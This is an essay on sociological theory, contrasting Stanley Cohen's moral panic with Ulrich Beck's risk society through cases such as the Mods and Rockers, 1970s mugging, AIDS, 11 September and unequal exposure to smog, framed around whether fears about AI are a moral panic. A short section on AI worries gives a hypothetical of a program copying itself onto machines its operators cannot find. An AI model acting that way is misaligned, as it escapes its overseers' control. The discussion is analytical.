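# Threats to moral order and threats of physical harm in concern about AI

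## What moral panic and risk society mean

A moral panic is an exaggerated social reaction to a person, group or condition that people see as a threat to their society's values and interests. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in 1972, in a study of teenagers who fought in English seaside towns. "Risk society" is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science produce, such as radioactive fallout.

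A moral panic concerns a threat to the moral order, the shared values, norms and social boundaries by which a group tells acceptable conduct from deviant conduct. The anxieties of a risk society concern material hazards, which can injure or kill people or destroy what they live on, whatever those people value. For example, a decline in Sunday observance is a loss only to people who care about it, while plutonium can kill people whether or not they care about it.

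Both terms are relevant to a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers, company heads and members of the public fear that AI systems could kill everyone, escape human control, or leave people with little say in their own societies. Some critics reply that these fears are a moral panic. Whether that label fits depends partly on the kind of threat people fear. The kind of threat does not determine whether the fear is justified, because fears of physical harm and fears for the moral order can each be well founded or groundless.

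### Cohen and the Mods and Rockers

Cohen's idea grew out of minor events. *On Folk Devils, Moral Panics and New Wave Public Health* recounts how two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, clashed at beaches in southern England on public holiday weekends in 1964. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) paid less attention to the fighting than to how newspapers, police, magistrates and politicians responded to it.

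Newspapers misreported the events at Clacton, one of the resorts. Cohen catalogued the errors, and *The Myth of Moral Panics*, a later book critical of the whole concept, summarises them. Reporters wrote of "gangs" when most of the groups had no structure. They gave Mods and Rockers distinct identities before the young people had divided into two camps. They described an "invasion from London", although a Bank Holiday trip to Clacton was a tradition and many of those arrested were local. Editorials and feature articles then commented on these reports instead of on the events, and the errors shaped the wider reaction.

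That reaction led the police to arrest more people and the courts to convict more after Clacton, Cavanagh (2007) notes in *Taxonomies of anxiety*. Cavanagh compares this with what the sociologist Jock Young had found among marijuana smokers, where indignation in the press leads to arrests, the arrests push up the crime figures, and the figures alarm the press. Cohen also argued that publicity could make the misbehaviour worse. He later had doubts about this, and in the introduction to his third edition he called the link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book.

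From this case he drew a general sequence. Some condition, episode or group comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take to "the moral barricades", accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and people find ways of coping or return to old ones. The object of concern then fades from view, or deteriorates and becomes more visible. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others change the law or the way people in a society think of themselves.

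A moral panic centres on a folk devil, the person or group who comes to embody the threat. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, stresses that in Cohen's account the panic is really about deeper anxieties, which the folk devil only represents. The Mods and Rockers, for example, represented adults' unease about the young. Moral panics also tend to involve moral entrepreneurs, people who campaign for others to recognise something as morally wrong and treat it that way.

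### How sociologists recognise a moral panic

The usual checklist for a moral panic comes from the textbook *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009; first published in 1994), which lists five features. The first is concern, or anxiety about some reported conduct, and the second is hostility towards the folk devils responsible for it. The third is consensus, meaning wide agreement, especially among elites and in the media, that the threat is serious and that somebody should act. The fourth is disproportion, the gap between the reaction and the actual size of the threat. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the panic starts and ends suddenly. Cohen holds firmly to volatility and considers a "permanent moral panic" a contradiction in terms, because a panic dies down on its own.

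Consensus has become harder to find since 1964, when members of the English establishment more or less agreed in public. Folk devils now have defenders, counter-experts and media of their own, so an episode that begins as a panic may end as a political quarrel between roughly equal sides.

Disproportion matters most, because without it there is no panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda define a moral panic as a scare about deviants who supposedly menace a society's culture, way of life and central values, and by "scare" they mean that the fear exceeds the threat. Sometimes there is no threat at all. In the early twentieth century, American newspapers and novelists described a "white slave traffic" in which conspirators kidnapped young women and forced them into prostitution. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women across state lines for prostitution. According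 to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody at the time found a single case of kidnapping and forced prostitution. In other cases the threat is real but exaggerated. Methamphetamine does real harm, but it was an exaggeration to claim, for example, that trying it produces "instant addiction".

The sociologist David Garland thinks the checklist leaves out two essential parts of Cohen's idea (Garland 2008, *On the concept of moral panic*). The first is a moral dimension, by which he mainly means the soul-searching that goes on during these episodes. The second is the belief that the offending conduct is a symptom of something wider, which people express by saying "It's not just this" and naming other problems.

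Garland's example is the reaction to a run of shootings in London in February 2007, which killed five people, some of them boys in their mid-teens. Tony Blair, then prime minister, asked people not to treat the deaths as "a metaphor for the state of British society". Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, did treat them that way. He said Britain needed to be "recivilized", and his evidence included obesity, apathetic voters, cocaine, children's allergies, asthma, premature babies and poor foreign-language skills. Asthma has nothing to do with handguns, and it belongs on the list only if the shootings are seen as one sign among many of a general collapse. Police figures at the time indicated that murder and gun crime were falling, though Garland adds in a note that murders had risen over the previous two decades.

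He therefore attributes the real disturbance to people's fear for an established value system. The shootings were physical violence, but the panic was about what sort of country Britain had become.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda retell an episode from Brazil in which a religious settlement posed almost no physical threat and was a danger chiefly to an idea of what Brazil was. In 1893 a wandering preacher, Antonio Conselheiro, founded the settlement at Canudos, in the remote north-east, and thousands of people joined him to await the Day of Judgment. As far as anyone could tell, they were breaking no criminal law. But Brazil had abolished slavery in 1888 and overthrown its monarchy in 1889, and urban Brazilians, proud of their progress, were ashamed of the backlands. Newspapers covered the settlement daily, almost always on the front page. Material interests also played a part, as landowners who had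 lost their labourers wanted action and so did the Catholic Church. In October 1897, after the settlers had beaten off three assaults, 8,000 troops bombarded Canudos into submission, killed thousands and burned all 5,000 houses.

### Beck and the hazards of progress

People can fear a hazard such as radiation without having a folk devil to blame. Beck (1992), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book *Risk Society*, defines risk as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" that modernisation itself brings about. His definition covers how the dangers of technical and economic development are discovered, administered, acknowledged and sometimes concealed, so it is broader than the everyday sense of risk as the chance of harm. Beck grants that risks are not new, but he describes those Columbus took as personal and suggestive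 of bravery, whereas nuclear fission and the storage of radioactive waste endanger people who never chose to take the risk.

His leading examples are radioactivity and the toxins and pollutants in air, water and food. The first distinctive feature of these hazards is that people cannot perceive them with their senses. Older hazards were easier to notice. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown, and anyone in a medieval street could smell that something was wrong.

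People therefore know these hazards only through science. Beck cites a 1985 report in which a West German council of environmental experts found DDT and two other toxic chemicals in mothers' milk, often in significant concentrations. The pesticides that contained them were already off the market, and the council could not say where the residues came from. Mothers could learn of the contamination only from laboratories, as could everyone who argued about it afterwards. Beck writes that hazards of this kind exist at first only in what people know or claim about them, so people can magnify them or play them down, and scientists, lawyers and the mass media gain power over what counts as dangerous.

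The hazards are also products of progress itself. The filth of medieval Paris came from too little hygienic technology, Beck argues, and the toxins of today come from industrial overproduction. The plants that create the wealth create the waste, so a society cannot escape the danger simply by developing further in the same direction. (He adds that such hazards sooner or later strike the people who profit from them as well.)

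People fear such hazards for the harm they may yet do. That harm is often irreversible and may take years to show. The victims of a nuclear accident include people born long afterward and far away. Beck points out that private insurers do not cover nuclear plants, and takes this as a sign that danger can no longer be estimated in the usual way, from the record of past accidents. People who fear such an accident have to judge whether the fear is reasonable before there are any casualties.

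### Disapproval and uncertainty

Garland contrasts the "anxious disapproval of moral threats" in moral panics with the "fearful uncertainty about material hazards" in a risk society. To disapprove, a person must have some idea of who is misbehaving and what rule they are breaking, but a person can be afraid and uncertain without knowing either. After a radiation leak, for example, people may disapprove of the company responsible, but not of the radiation itself.

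Garland's examples of the second kind of fear are global warming, nuclear disaster and biological hazards. These threaten "the health and welfare of a population", whereas a moral panic concerns the moral code of a particular group. Cohen makes much the same distinction. He says that the British alarm over BSE, or "mad cow disease", was not a moral panic, and that the distinction would disappear only if people came to see taking such risks as primarily a moral rather than technical matter.

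Sheldon Ungar drew the contrast more sharply in a 2001 article called *Moral Panic versus the Risk Society*, which Garland and Cavanagh both discuss. In Cavanagh's account of the article, blame in a moral panic settles on a folk devil, but blame for a risk passes unpredictably from one institution to another until it settles on the routine practices of some faceless corporate body. Powerful people tend to start moral panics and direct them at people with less power, while alarm about risks more often begins among ordinary citizens and makes trouble for the powerful. Experts lend their authority to moral panics, but scientific claims about risks conflict and nobody can settle them. Ungar also argues that because risks lie in the future, nobody can check them against the facts, so concern about them can't be called disproportionate in the way a panic can.

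Both Garland and Cavanagh think the scheme is too clean, and Cavanagh found its two patterns mixed together in British press fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000. Ungar surely goes too far on disproportion. No one can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, but people who predict one rely on evidence and on reasoning about causes, and they can get both wrong. Garland allows that a sociologist can find solid ground, "or something close to it", when measuring the size of a risk. Ungar does establish that the check is different, since a sociologist can count the arrests at Clacton but cannot work out how likely a reactor is to fail by counting.

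### Three worries about AI

The fears about AI that attract the word "panic" are mostly of three sorts.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of every human. People who take it seriously describe several ways this could happen, including a very capable system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival and a person using AI to build a weapon such as an engineered pathogen.

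Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. A small example would be a program that copied itself onto machines its operators could not find and kept running there. Loss of control need not kill anyone, but many people who fear human extinction from AI think it is the most likely way extinction would happen.

Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that gives people that influence. Employers who no longer need workers have less reason to listen to them, and governments that no longer need soldiers or taxpayers have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen gradually and without injuring anyone, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

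### What people claim when they call a worry a moral panic

Calling one of these worries a moral panic implies that people need not believe it, or at least not fully. Garland describes the term as a way of saying no to "the forces of hyperbole and hysteria". It is almost always used by outsiders, and the people it describes do not think they are panicking and would dispute the label.

In Garland's reconstruction, the young sociologists who adopted the term "moral panic" around 1970 were telling respectable society both that the problem was smaller than it thought, with no one getting hurt, and that its rules were out of date, with no one doing wrong. A critic of alarm over soft drugs or long hair could make the factual and moral claims together and hardly notice the difference. The difference becomes important when people fear death. Telling them to be more broad-minded doesn't answer a fear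 of being killed, so a critic has only the factual claim and must show that the danger is small.

Cohen used the term "moral panic" more carefully than many who have borrowed it. He writes that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent and significance, either in itself or compared with other, more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing doesn't exist or that the reaction rests on fantasy. A critic who calls concern about AI a moral panic in Cohen's sense is therefore claiming that the concern is excessive, and should give some account of how much would be warranted. Sociology offers little help with this. Cohen went on to study denial, in which people react too little to something terrible, but Garland observes that the field has never developed a category for a proportionate reaction.

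Calling an outcry a moral panic also tends to shift analysts' attention from whether the people involved might be right to why they picked this folk devil at this moment. Garland reports the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that much work of this kind never shows that the hidden anxieties exist, or that they, rather than the visible problem, produced the outcry.

The sceptic Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were vastly overblown, and he set out to write a book showing that child pornography on the internet was another. In *Beyond Tolerance* (2001), he reported that he had been wrong, that there was a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and that the public was worrying too little.

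Not every exaggerated fear is a moral panic. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and a quarter of the population received a vaccine before the government abandoned the programme as unnecessary. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the episode among fears that were out of proportion to their causes, but they explain that an exaggerated fear becomes a moral panic only when people attach it to a folk devil. The swine flu scare had no folk devil, and the officials were just wrong about a virus. A critic of AI fears could likewise believe that concern about extinction is a harmful misjudgement of a physical danger, without calling it a moral panic.

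## "Smog is democratic": who is exposed to modern hazards

Plutonium can kill people whatever they value, but some people are more likely to be exposed to it than others. Beck appears to deny this in his best-known line, from *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*: "Reduced to a formula, poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." Poverty is hierarchic because it falls on the people at the bottom of a society, while smog seems to affect everyone.

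If the formula is true, everybody has reason to fear modern hazards, including people who have no values in common and people who make money from the hazards. That would make these hazards very different from the threats in a moral panic. But Beck qualifies the formula considerably, and his critics qualify it further.

### Shared air and shrinking escape routes

Beck arrives at the formula by asking whether money buys safety, and he first grants that it buys quite a lot. A family with savings can choose a cleaner district or a second house in the country. Educated shoppers can read the news about pollution and change what they eat. They can avoid the liver of old steers, which contains a lot of lead, and some plan their menus so that the heavy metals in North Sea fish and the chemicals in pork and tea cancel each other out. Beck is at least partly joking about the menus, and adds that the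 mixture may be worse. He accepts that such caution could rebuild the old inequalities on a new level.

Beck thinks, though, that these private ways to escape pollution become fewer as it grows, even while companies advertise more of them. Avoidance may still help with some foods, but it helps less with water, because all social classes drink from the same pipe, and hardly at all with air. Forests were dying even in rural districts far from any factory. To protect themselves properly, people would have to stop eating, drinking and breathing, and Beck adds that even this would help only to a degree.

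The argument depends on how these hazards reach people. People choose most of the things that make them rich or comfortable and can usually refuse a product, but nobody can refuse the things that carry pollutants. Beck calls these pollutants the "stowaways" of normal consumption.

Modern hazards also cross borders. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry, but pollution from other countries was killing their trees. Lakes in Canada became acidic, and researchers found DDT in Antarctic penguins. A government cannot deal with this by regulating its own factories. Beck writes that the life of a blade of grass in the Bavarian Forest has come to depend on international agreements.

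These examples show how far the pollutants travel, not how much of them each person takes in. DDT reached Antarctica, but Beck also quotes a German development expert who had watched people in Sri Lanka spread the powder with their bare hands until they were white with it. A farm worker in Sri Lanka had far more reason to worry about DDT than a shopper in Munich, though both had some.

### The boomerang effect

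Beck also claims that modern hazards sooner or later strike those who produce or profit from them, which he calls the boomerang effect. This claim is narrower than the one about borders. Acid rain that kills trees in Norway has crossed a border, but it has not struck the people who caused it.

His main example is farming. Between 1951 and 1983 German farmers increased their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare, and between 1975 and 1983 their use of agricultural chemicals rose from 25,000 to 35,000 tonnes. Yields grew by less, with grain doubling and potatoes rising by a fifth. Meanwhile, farming was making the soil less fertile and more prone to erosion, and causing the loss of plants and animals it relies on.

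The damage can also be economic. Land prices fall where a company builds or even plans a nuclear or coal-fired power station, and owners of dying forests lose the value of their trees. Beck calls this "ecological expropriation", since the owners still have legal title to something that is no longer worth much. During a smog alert, the factories that made the smog have to stop work along with everyone else. And when rich countries move dangerous production overseas, some of the danger comes back to them as pesticide residues in imported fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves.

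The kind of loss matters. An investor whose land falls in price suffers a real loss, but he does not have to breathe the air next to the refinery. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, a critical review of Beck's theory, objects that the boomerang "rarely returns to the pitcher", and cites the social theorist David Goldblatt for the view that boomerang effects are the exception. Mythen's complaint that Beck argues from a few striking examples is fair, but Mythen does not count cases either, so his "rarely" is about as well supported as Beck's "sooner or later".

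"Sooner or later" is also hard to refute, because a hazard that has not yet harmed the people who profit from it may still do so. The West German council that reported DDT in mothers' milk also feared that nitrate from fertiliser would reach the deep groundwater years or decades after farmers had spread it, when some of them would have retired or died. Without a time limit, the boomerang effect is compatible with many people profiting from a hazard and never suffering from it.

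### Wealth at the top, risks at the bottom

On the page before the smog formula, Beck says nearly the opposite, that risks have historically followed the class pattern in reverse: "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom." Unskilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs than skilled ones. Radiation and toxic chemicals at work affect some occupations much more than others. Cheap housing is near industry, so people with low incomes live with permanent pollution, and they put up with more of it because they fear losing their wages. He says this "law" held for a long time and still applies to some central kinds of risk.

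Beck is scathing about people who forget that some are more exposed than others. A council of experts had reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replies that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The council conceded in its next sentence that children living near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead in their bodies. Beck complains that the experts sorted people by region and age but never by income or occupation.

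Between countries, Beck finds a "systematic 'attraction' between extreme poverty and extreme risk", because firms move hazardous plants to places where wages are low and safety rules mostly go unenforced. He reprints two reports from the magazine *Der Spiegel*. One describes Villa Parisi, a Brazilian slum of 15,000 people among steel and chemical works, where the rain was acidic enough to eat through iron roofs within a year and the supermarkets sold gas masks. Most of the children had asthma, bronchitis, other diseases of the nose and throat, or rashes. The other report concerns Bhopal in India, where a toxic cloud escaped from a chemical factory in 1984. By the end of that week the magazine put the dead at 3,000 and the injured at as many as 200,000.

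Two readings of Beck's "democratic" fit the rest of the chapter. One is that nobody is exempt, because money lowers a person's exposure to smog without bringing it to zero. The other is that the advantage of the rich shrinks as the hazard grows. Both are weaker than the claim that everyone gets the same dose, which Beck can't mean unless he contradicted himself within two pages. He also doesn't mean that people had a say in the hazard, since nobody in Bhopal, for example, voted for the factory.

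Beck appears to hold that modern hazards affect people unequally at first but eventually reach everyone. He writes that they leave no class of people alone, though some have not been affected yet. He also says that risks divide people into winners and losers only partially, and only until the hazards have fully developed, after which "the advantages and differences melt away".

In a later article, *Climate for Change, or How to Create a Green Modernity?*, Beck (2010) writes more directly that climate change "is both hierarchical and democratic". It is hierarchical because it threatens the survival of the poorest people of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, although they did least to cause it. It is democratic because, as the threat to the planet grows, even the wealthiest are less likely to avoid it. This is a claim about degree, and people can check it separately for each hazard.

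### Is smog itself democratic?

The claim that smog is democratic holds up poorly for smog itself. The sociologist Alan Scott, whom Mythen quotes, argued that smog is as hierarchical as poverty "so long as some places are less smoggy than others". Some places are less smoggy, and they usually cost more to live in.

In 1999 the campaign group Friends of the Earth compared the locations of large polluting industrial sites in England and Wales with local incomes. It found 662 of the sites in areas where average household income was below £15,000 a year, and only five where it was above £30,000.

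Those two numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because there were far fewer richer areas where a site could have stood. They also count factories, not what residents inhaled. Air pollution drifts, and much of it comes from traffic, so a family five miles from the nearest chimney may still breathe dirty air. The comparison also does not explain how the pattern arose. Firms may have chosen poor districts, or the chimneys may have lowered rents until only poorer people moved in. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that industrial pollution reaches everyone equally. Because the harm from dirty air depends on how much of it a person breathes and for how long, where people live can affect their health.

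"Smog is democratic" is true only in a limited sense. A rich family in a smoggy city can't entirely avoid the city's air, and smog damages their lungs by the same process as anyone else's. Their address and income affect how much smog they breathe, but their opinions don't. In that respect smog is still a material hazard, and unequal exposure doesn't turn the fear of it into a concern about moral order.

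Mythen's own example is Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005. The storm threatened the whole city. People with cars drove out, but many of the city's poor, most of them African American, had no transport and could not leave. Unlike with smog, people can see a hurricane coming and get out of its way for a few days. But the case shows that even a cheap means of escape can be out of some people's reach.

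### Curran's objection and Beck's reply

Critics like Mythen argue that class still matters in a society preoccupied with hazards. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, argues that it matters more than before. He accepts Beck's premise that modern societies produce more and more "bads", things such as pollution and danger that people would pay to avoid, but he draws the opposite conclusion about class. As bads multiply, the ability to avoid them becomes more valuable, and people who are wealthier than their neighbours can avoid them.

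If there are only so many houses upwind of a refinery, the families who can pay most will take them, and everybody else will live downwind. Curran stresses that relative wealth both lets the advantaged reduce their exposure and forces other people to face what remains.

Curran says Beck went wrong by treating risk as one undifferentiated catastrophe. Wealth makes no difference if a hazard destroys everything, but most hazards don't. They vary in how much damage they do and in how well experts can calculate them. Curran argues that once the theory allows for these differences, it becomes a theory of how class inequality grows.

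Beck replied in the same journal. He credited Curran with working out who can live in less exposed places and who has little choice, but objected that Curran had considered only individual risks, not systemic ones. Roughly, an individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm, for instance by living beside that refinery, while a systemic risk is the chance that something on which whole societies depend will fail. States, companies, scientists, courts and the mass media are involved in producing and managing systemic risks, and in Beck's view nobody can understand these risks by adding up the life chances of individuals. He concluded that "class" was "too soft a category" for the resulting inequalities.

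In a working paper of the same year, *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, Beck (2013) gives as examples the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, the attacks of 11 September 2001, climate change, the financial crisis and the euro crisis. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, governments took over risks that big banks had created, then passed the cost to pensioners through austerity. Conflicts arose between debtor and lender countries, and between countries that produced risks and countries that suffered from them. Sociologists who rank households by wealth within one nation will miss much of this.

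Beck also denied having predicted equality. He complained that the only alternative to class that class theorists could imagine was that inequality was declining. He thought inequality was becoming more extreme, in forms that the old categories did not describe.

The reply is a fair criticism of method, since somebody who studied only rich and poor districts of Hamburg would learn nothing about farmers in the Sahel. But it does very little to support the claim that smog is democratic. When pensioners pay for the mistakes of banks, harm passes from stronger people to weaker ones. If hazards make inequality more extreme, Curran is right about the direction, even if "class" is the wrong word for it. Beck's point that hazards cross the borders within which governments act is still a good one, but it has little to do with how equally people suffer.

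Curran responded in *What is a critical theory of the risk society?* (2013), which takes up Beck's distinctions between risk and catastrophe and between individual and systemic risks. According to Vincent (2017), in *Book Review*, Curran's 2016 book examines how climate change and the 2008 financial crisis affect people with less money, education and social connection. Beck might have thought these two kinds of case least suited to Curran's argument. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, as Vincent reports that Beck told Curran in private correspondence that Curran was going "with Beck beyond Beck".

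Unequal exposure also gives people who expect to escape most of a harm less reason to help prevent it. Beck hoped that shared danger would produce "communities of danger", in which people of different classes and nations would act together out of a common fear, though he left open how much strain such communities could bear. Climate change has been a discouraging test of that hope. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign-policy institute, observes that climate change does not unite citizens as the threat of invasion or terrorism does, partly because poor and powerless people are much more vulnerable to it than the rich and powerful.

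### How much exposure money can remove

An example with invented numbers helps show where Curran and Beck disagree. Two households live in the same smoggy city. The poor one breathes 100 units of pollution a year. The rich one buys air filters and a home in a less polluted area, which cut its exposure by 60 per cent, to 40 units. The 60-unit gap between them illustrates Scott's point.

If the smog doubles and the rich household's precautions work as well as before, the poor household breathes 200 units and the rich one 80. The gap has doubled to 120, so, as Curran says, money now protects its owners from twice as much harm. But Beck is right that the rich household has not escaped, because it also breathes twice as much smog as before, and four-fifths as much as the poor household did originally.

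Suppose instead that precautions become less effective as the smog thickens. Filters clog, the clean districts fill with haze, and the precautions money can buy now remove only 20 per cent of the exposure. The poor household breathes 200 units and the rich one 160. The gap has fallen from 60 to 40, as Beck expects when he says that private escape routes shrink.

The gap is the size of the hazard multiplied by the share of it that money can remove. Curran's conclusion holds if that share stays high while the hazard grows, and Beck's holds if the share drops faster than the hazard rises. In this example, with the smog doubled, the break-even share is 30 per cent. Neither man's theory can predict which side of the break-even point a given hazard will fall on, because that depends on prices and on physical facts such as how well filters work and how far the haze spreads.

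The share of the risk that wealth can remove approaches zero in a nuclear war. If the same rich household added a shelter, a remote cottage and a year's supply of food, its chance of dying in a world nuclear war might fall by 1 per cent, from 100 to 99 on the same sort of scale, which leaves class almost no difference to explain. Beck himself calls this "the worst, unthinkable case" of the boomerang effect, because a nuclear world war also destroys the aggressor. He describes a "limiting case" in which friend and foe, east and west, and the top and bottom of society all face the same danger.

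Even here, the equality depends on the scale of the war. Beck assumes a war after which nothing exists any more. A smaller war would leave survivors, and those who had lived far from a target or stored food would be much better off. Every hazard on Beck's list exposes everyone to some degree, but exposure is complete only if the destruction is total.

Beck points out that total war would equalise people only once it had happened, when nobody would be left to observe it. There is therefore no past case of perfectly equal exposure. Anyone who claims that a future catastrophe would spare no one, whether from nuclear weapons, an engineered disease or AI, has to argue from how it would unfold. They can't rely on the record of smaller disasters, in which money and distance have usually offered some protection.

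## Where threats to values and threats to life overlap

The most influential study of a moral panic after Cohen's book on the Mods and Rockers was about street robbery, which is a physical danger. Sociologists have since applied the term to alarm about child abuse, AIDS and terrorism, all of which injure or kill people. Conversely, people who begin by fearing pollution or nuclear accidents often end up arguing about how their neighbours ought to live.

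The distinction between threats to moral order and threats of physical harm still holds in these cases. But a single public alarm can include both kinds of fear, and classifying it as only one gets part of it wrong.

### Mugging in 1970s Britain

In August 1972 someone stabbed an elderly widower, Arthur Hills, to death near Waterloo Station in London, apparently to rob him, as he was going home from the theatre. A police officer called it "a mugging gone wrong", and the newspapers adopted the phrase, though until then they had mostly used "mugging" for crime in America. *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher and colleagues, 1978) traces what followed over the next thirteen months.

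The *Daily Mirror* said the police saw mugging as "a frightening new strain of crime". Hall and colleagues found little new about it except the name. In 1862 and 1863 Londoners feared "garrotting", in which robbers choked their victims in the street. Four years before Hills died, two unemployed men killed a well-dressed stranger in a bungled street robbery, and the press did not call it a mugging. Mugging was not an offence in English law, so prosecutors charged muggers with robbery or assault with intent to rob. The Metropolitan Police nevertheless calculated mugging figures back to 1968, when hardly anyone in Britain was using the word for British crimes. In March 1973 national newspapers announced that muggings in London had risen by 129 per cent in four years.

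By then three years had become the normal sentence for robbery with force, even for teenagers, and many judges admitted that this was unprecedented. In a *Daily Mail* poll in November 1972, 90 per cent of people wanted tougher punishments. In March 1973 a judge sentenced a boy from Handsworth, in Birmingham, to twenty years' detention, and two others to ten, for robbing and badly injuring a man on his way home from a pub. By October the press had moved on and was presenting fraud as the new public enemy.

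Hall and colleagues accept that muggers hurt people, and they express sorrow for the man in Handsworth. But they argue that the British feared more than robbery and came to treat mugging as "an index of the disintegration of the social order". The figure of the mugger combined worries about race, crime and the young. The word itself probably added to these fears. According to the Open University's *Discovering disorder*, a course on young people and delinquency, the British associated mugging with an America that they thought violent and racially divided.

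Garland points out that this took the concept of moral panic further than before. Street robbery plainly hurt people, whereas sociologists had said that soft drugs did not, so the argument depended much more on the figures. Hall and colleagues claimed that the figures did not show a dramatic worsening. Critcher, himself one of Hall's co-authors, calls this claim controversial in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008).

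One of Waddington's (1995) two objections in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, is that Hall and colleagues confused rates of change with increments. Suppose a city records 1,000 robberies in one year, 1,500 in the next and 2,100 in the year after that. The annual increase has grown from 500 to 600, but the rate of increase has fallen from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, so someone who looks only at rates may conclude that the problem is easing. Waddington thinks that the real figures, read properly, support the opposite of what Hall and colleagues concluded.

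Waddington's other objection is that they had no criterion of proportion. They called a reaction a panic when it went far beyond what a sober appraisal would support, but they gave no way to tell how strong a sober reaction would be. He explores this difficulty through racial attacks, a shrewd choice because few sociologists would have wanted to tell the victims that public concern about such attacks was a panic.

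Hall and colleagues could reply that crime figures are unreliable. Among the reasons they list are that the figures leave out unreported crimes and that police find more of an offence when they go looking for it. These are good reasons, but they cast as much doubt on any claim that muggings hardly rose as on the claim that they rose by 129 per cent.

Waddington's objections do much less to weaken the other half of the argument. Even if robberies were rising fast, that would not explain why people saw them as the collapse of a way of life, or why a judge sentenced a boy to twenty years. The public could have been right that the streets were getting more dangerous and still have been worrying about race and national decline. Jock Young, who may have been the first person to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, later helped to found a school of criminology that told the left to "take crime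 seriously". One can accept that advice and still think that the newspapers of 1972 were concerned with more than crime.

### Satanic abuse, AIDS and 11 September

In the early 1990s many people in Britain came to believe that groups of Satan-worshippers were abusing children in secret rituals. A similar alarm had spread through the United States. They feared grave physical harm to children, which would horrify people with ordinary moral views. Garland judges that the threat was "entirely delusional", like the witches of early modern Europe, but he wrote in 2008 that some people were still in prison because of the reaction to it.

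Sociologists cite a threat to moral order to explain why people believed the stories. Smoczyński (2016), in *Mapping New Research Directions in the Sociology of Moral Panic*, traces the American alarm to fundamentalist Protestants, whose culture had been losing its hold on the country since the late nineteenth century. They revived the myth of the witches' sabbath, and the campaign against imaginary Satanists helped to hold their community together. This explanation fits the fundamentalists better than it fits the other movements that joined them, which were not defending a declining Protestant culture.

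AIDS was almost the reverse case, because the danger was real. The disease has killed more than 40 million people, far more than even those who feared it in the early 1980s could have guessed. But some people also treated it as a judgment on how those who caught it had lived. British tabloids called it the "gay plague", and in 1986 James Anderton, the chief constable of Greater Manchester, described the people catching it as swirling about in a cesspit of their own making.

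Garland cites the critic Simon Watney's 1987 book about the reaction to AIDS as an account of projection, in which a society attributes its own guilt and mixed feelings to a convenient group. On this view, people pick a folk devil that lets them avoid looking at themselves. Moral disapproval may also have led some people to fear AIDS too little and take less care, since anyone who believed it was a punishment for gay men had a reason to think he was safe.

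Watney also doubted the idea of disproportion. He argued that a sociologist who calls a reaction excessive is only comparing it with the sociologist's own picture of the problem, and that power decides which picture is accepted. Garland thinks sociologists can measure the size of a problem, and concedes the point only for the problem's moral side, on which he expects people to go on disagreeing. AIDS supports his view, because doctors could count infections and learn how the virus spread, but those findings could not establish whether Anderton was right about sin.

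The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Garland thinks the reaction met all the usual criteria for a moral panic, including hostility and disproportion, and that people also felt a way of life was under threat. Nine days after the attacks, President George W. Bush told Congress that the attackers hated Americans' freedoms. Beck, however, counted the attacks among the risks that endanger whole societies.

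Both classifications are reasonable, because people were afraid of dying in another attack and also afraid for the kind of country they lived in. The two fears differed in how soon anyone could assess them. The talk of freedom and civilisation was there for everybody to hear within days. But early in 2002, after someone had sent anthrax through the post, nobody knew how likely further attacks were. Several years passed before writers such as John Mueller, in a book called *Overblown*, argued at length that the danger had been much smaller than the response to it. (Sociologists' early reluctance to call the reaction a panic was partly a matter of tact.)

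### Beck's "implicit ethics"

Those four cases all started from things that people did, or supposedly did, to other people. Beck starts from pollution and radiation. In a passage headed "Implicit Ethics" in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he argues that a statement about a hazard always involves values as well as facts.

Suppose a laboratory finds a lot of lead in the blood of children who live near a smelter. Beck says this finding becomes a risk of modern industry only if somebody adds a causal account and a standard by which the result is wrong. The causal account is that the lead came from the smelter and the smelter is there because of how the economy works. The standard might be the expectation that parents can live near their work without poisoning their children. Beck describes this standard as a background of "lost security and broken trust". He thinks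 every hazard claim leads back sooner or later to an old question, "how do we wish to live?"

The causal account matters because it determines who gets blamed. When German forests began to die, people first suspected bark beetles, squirrels and the local forestry office. Carmakers and the owners of coal-fired power stations had to defend themselves once people suspected industry. Beck remarks that companies under suspicion lose customers and pay for expensive advertising whether or not the science is sound. An industry in that position resembles a folk devil, although it can afford a much better legal defence than the Mods and Rockers could.

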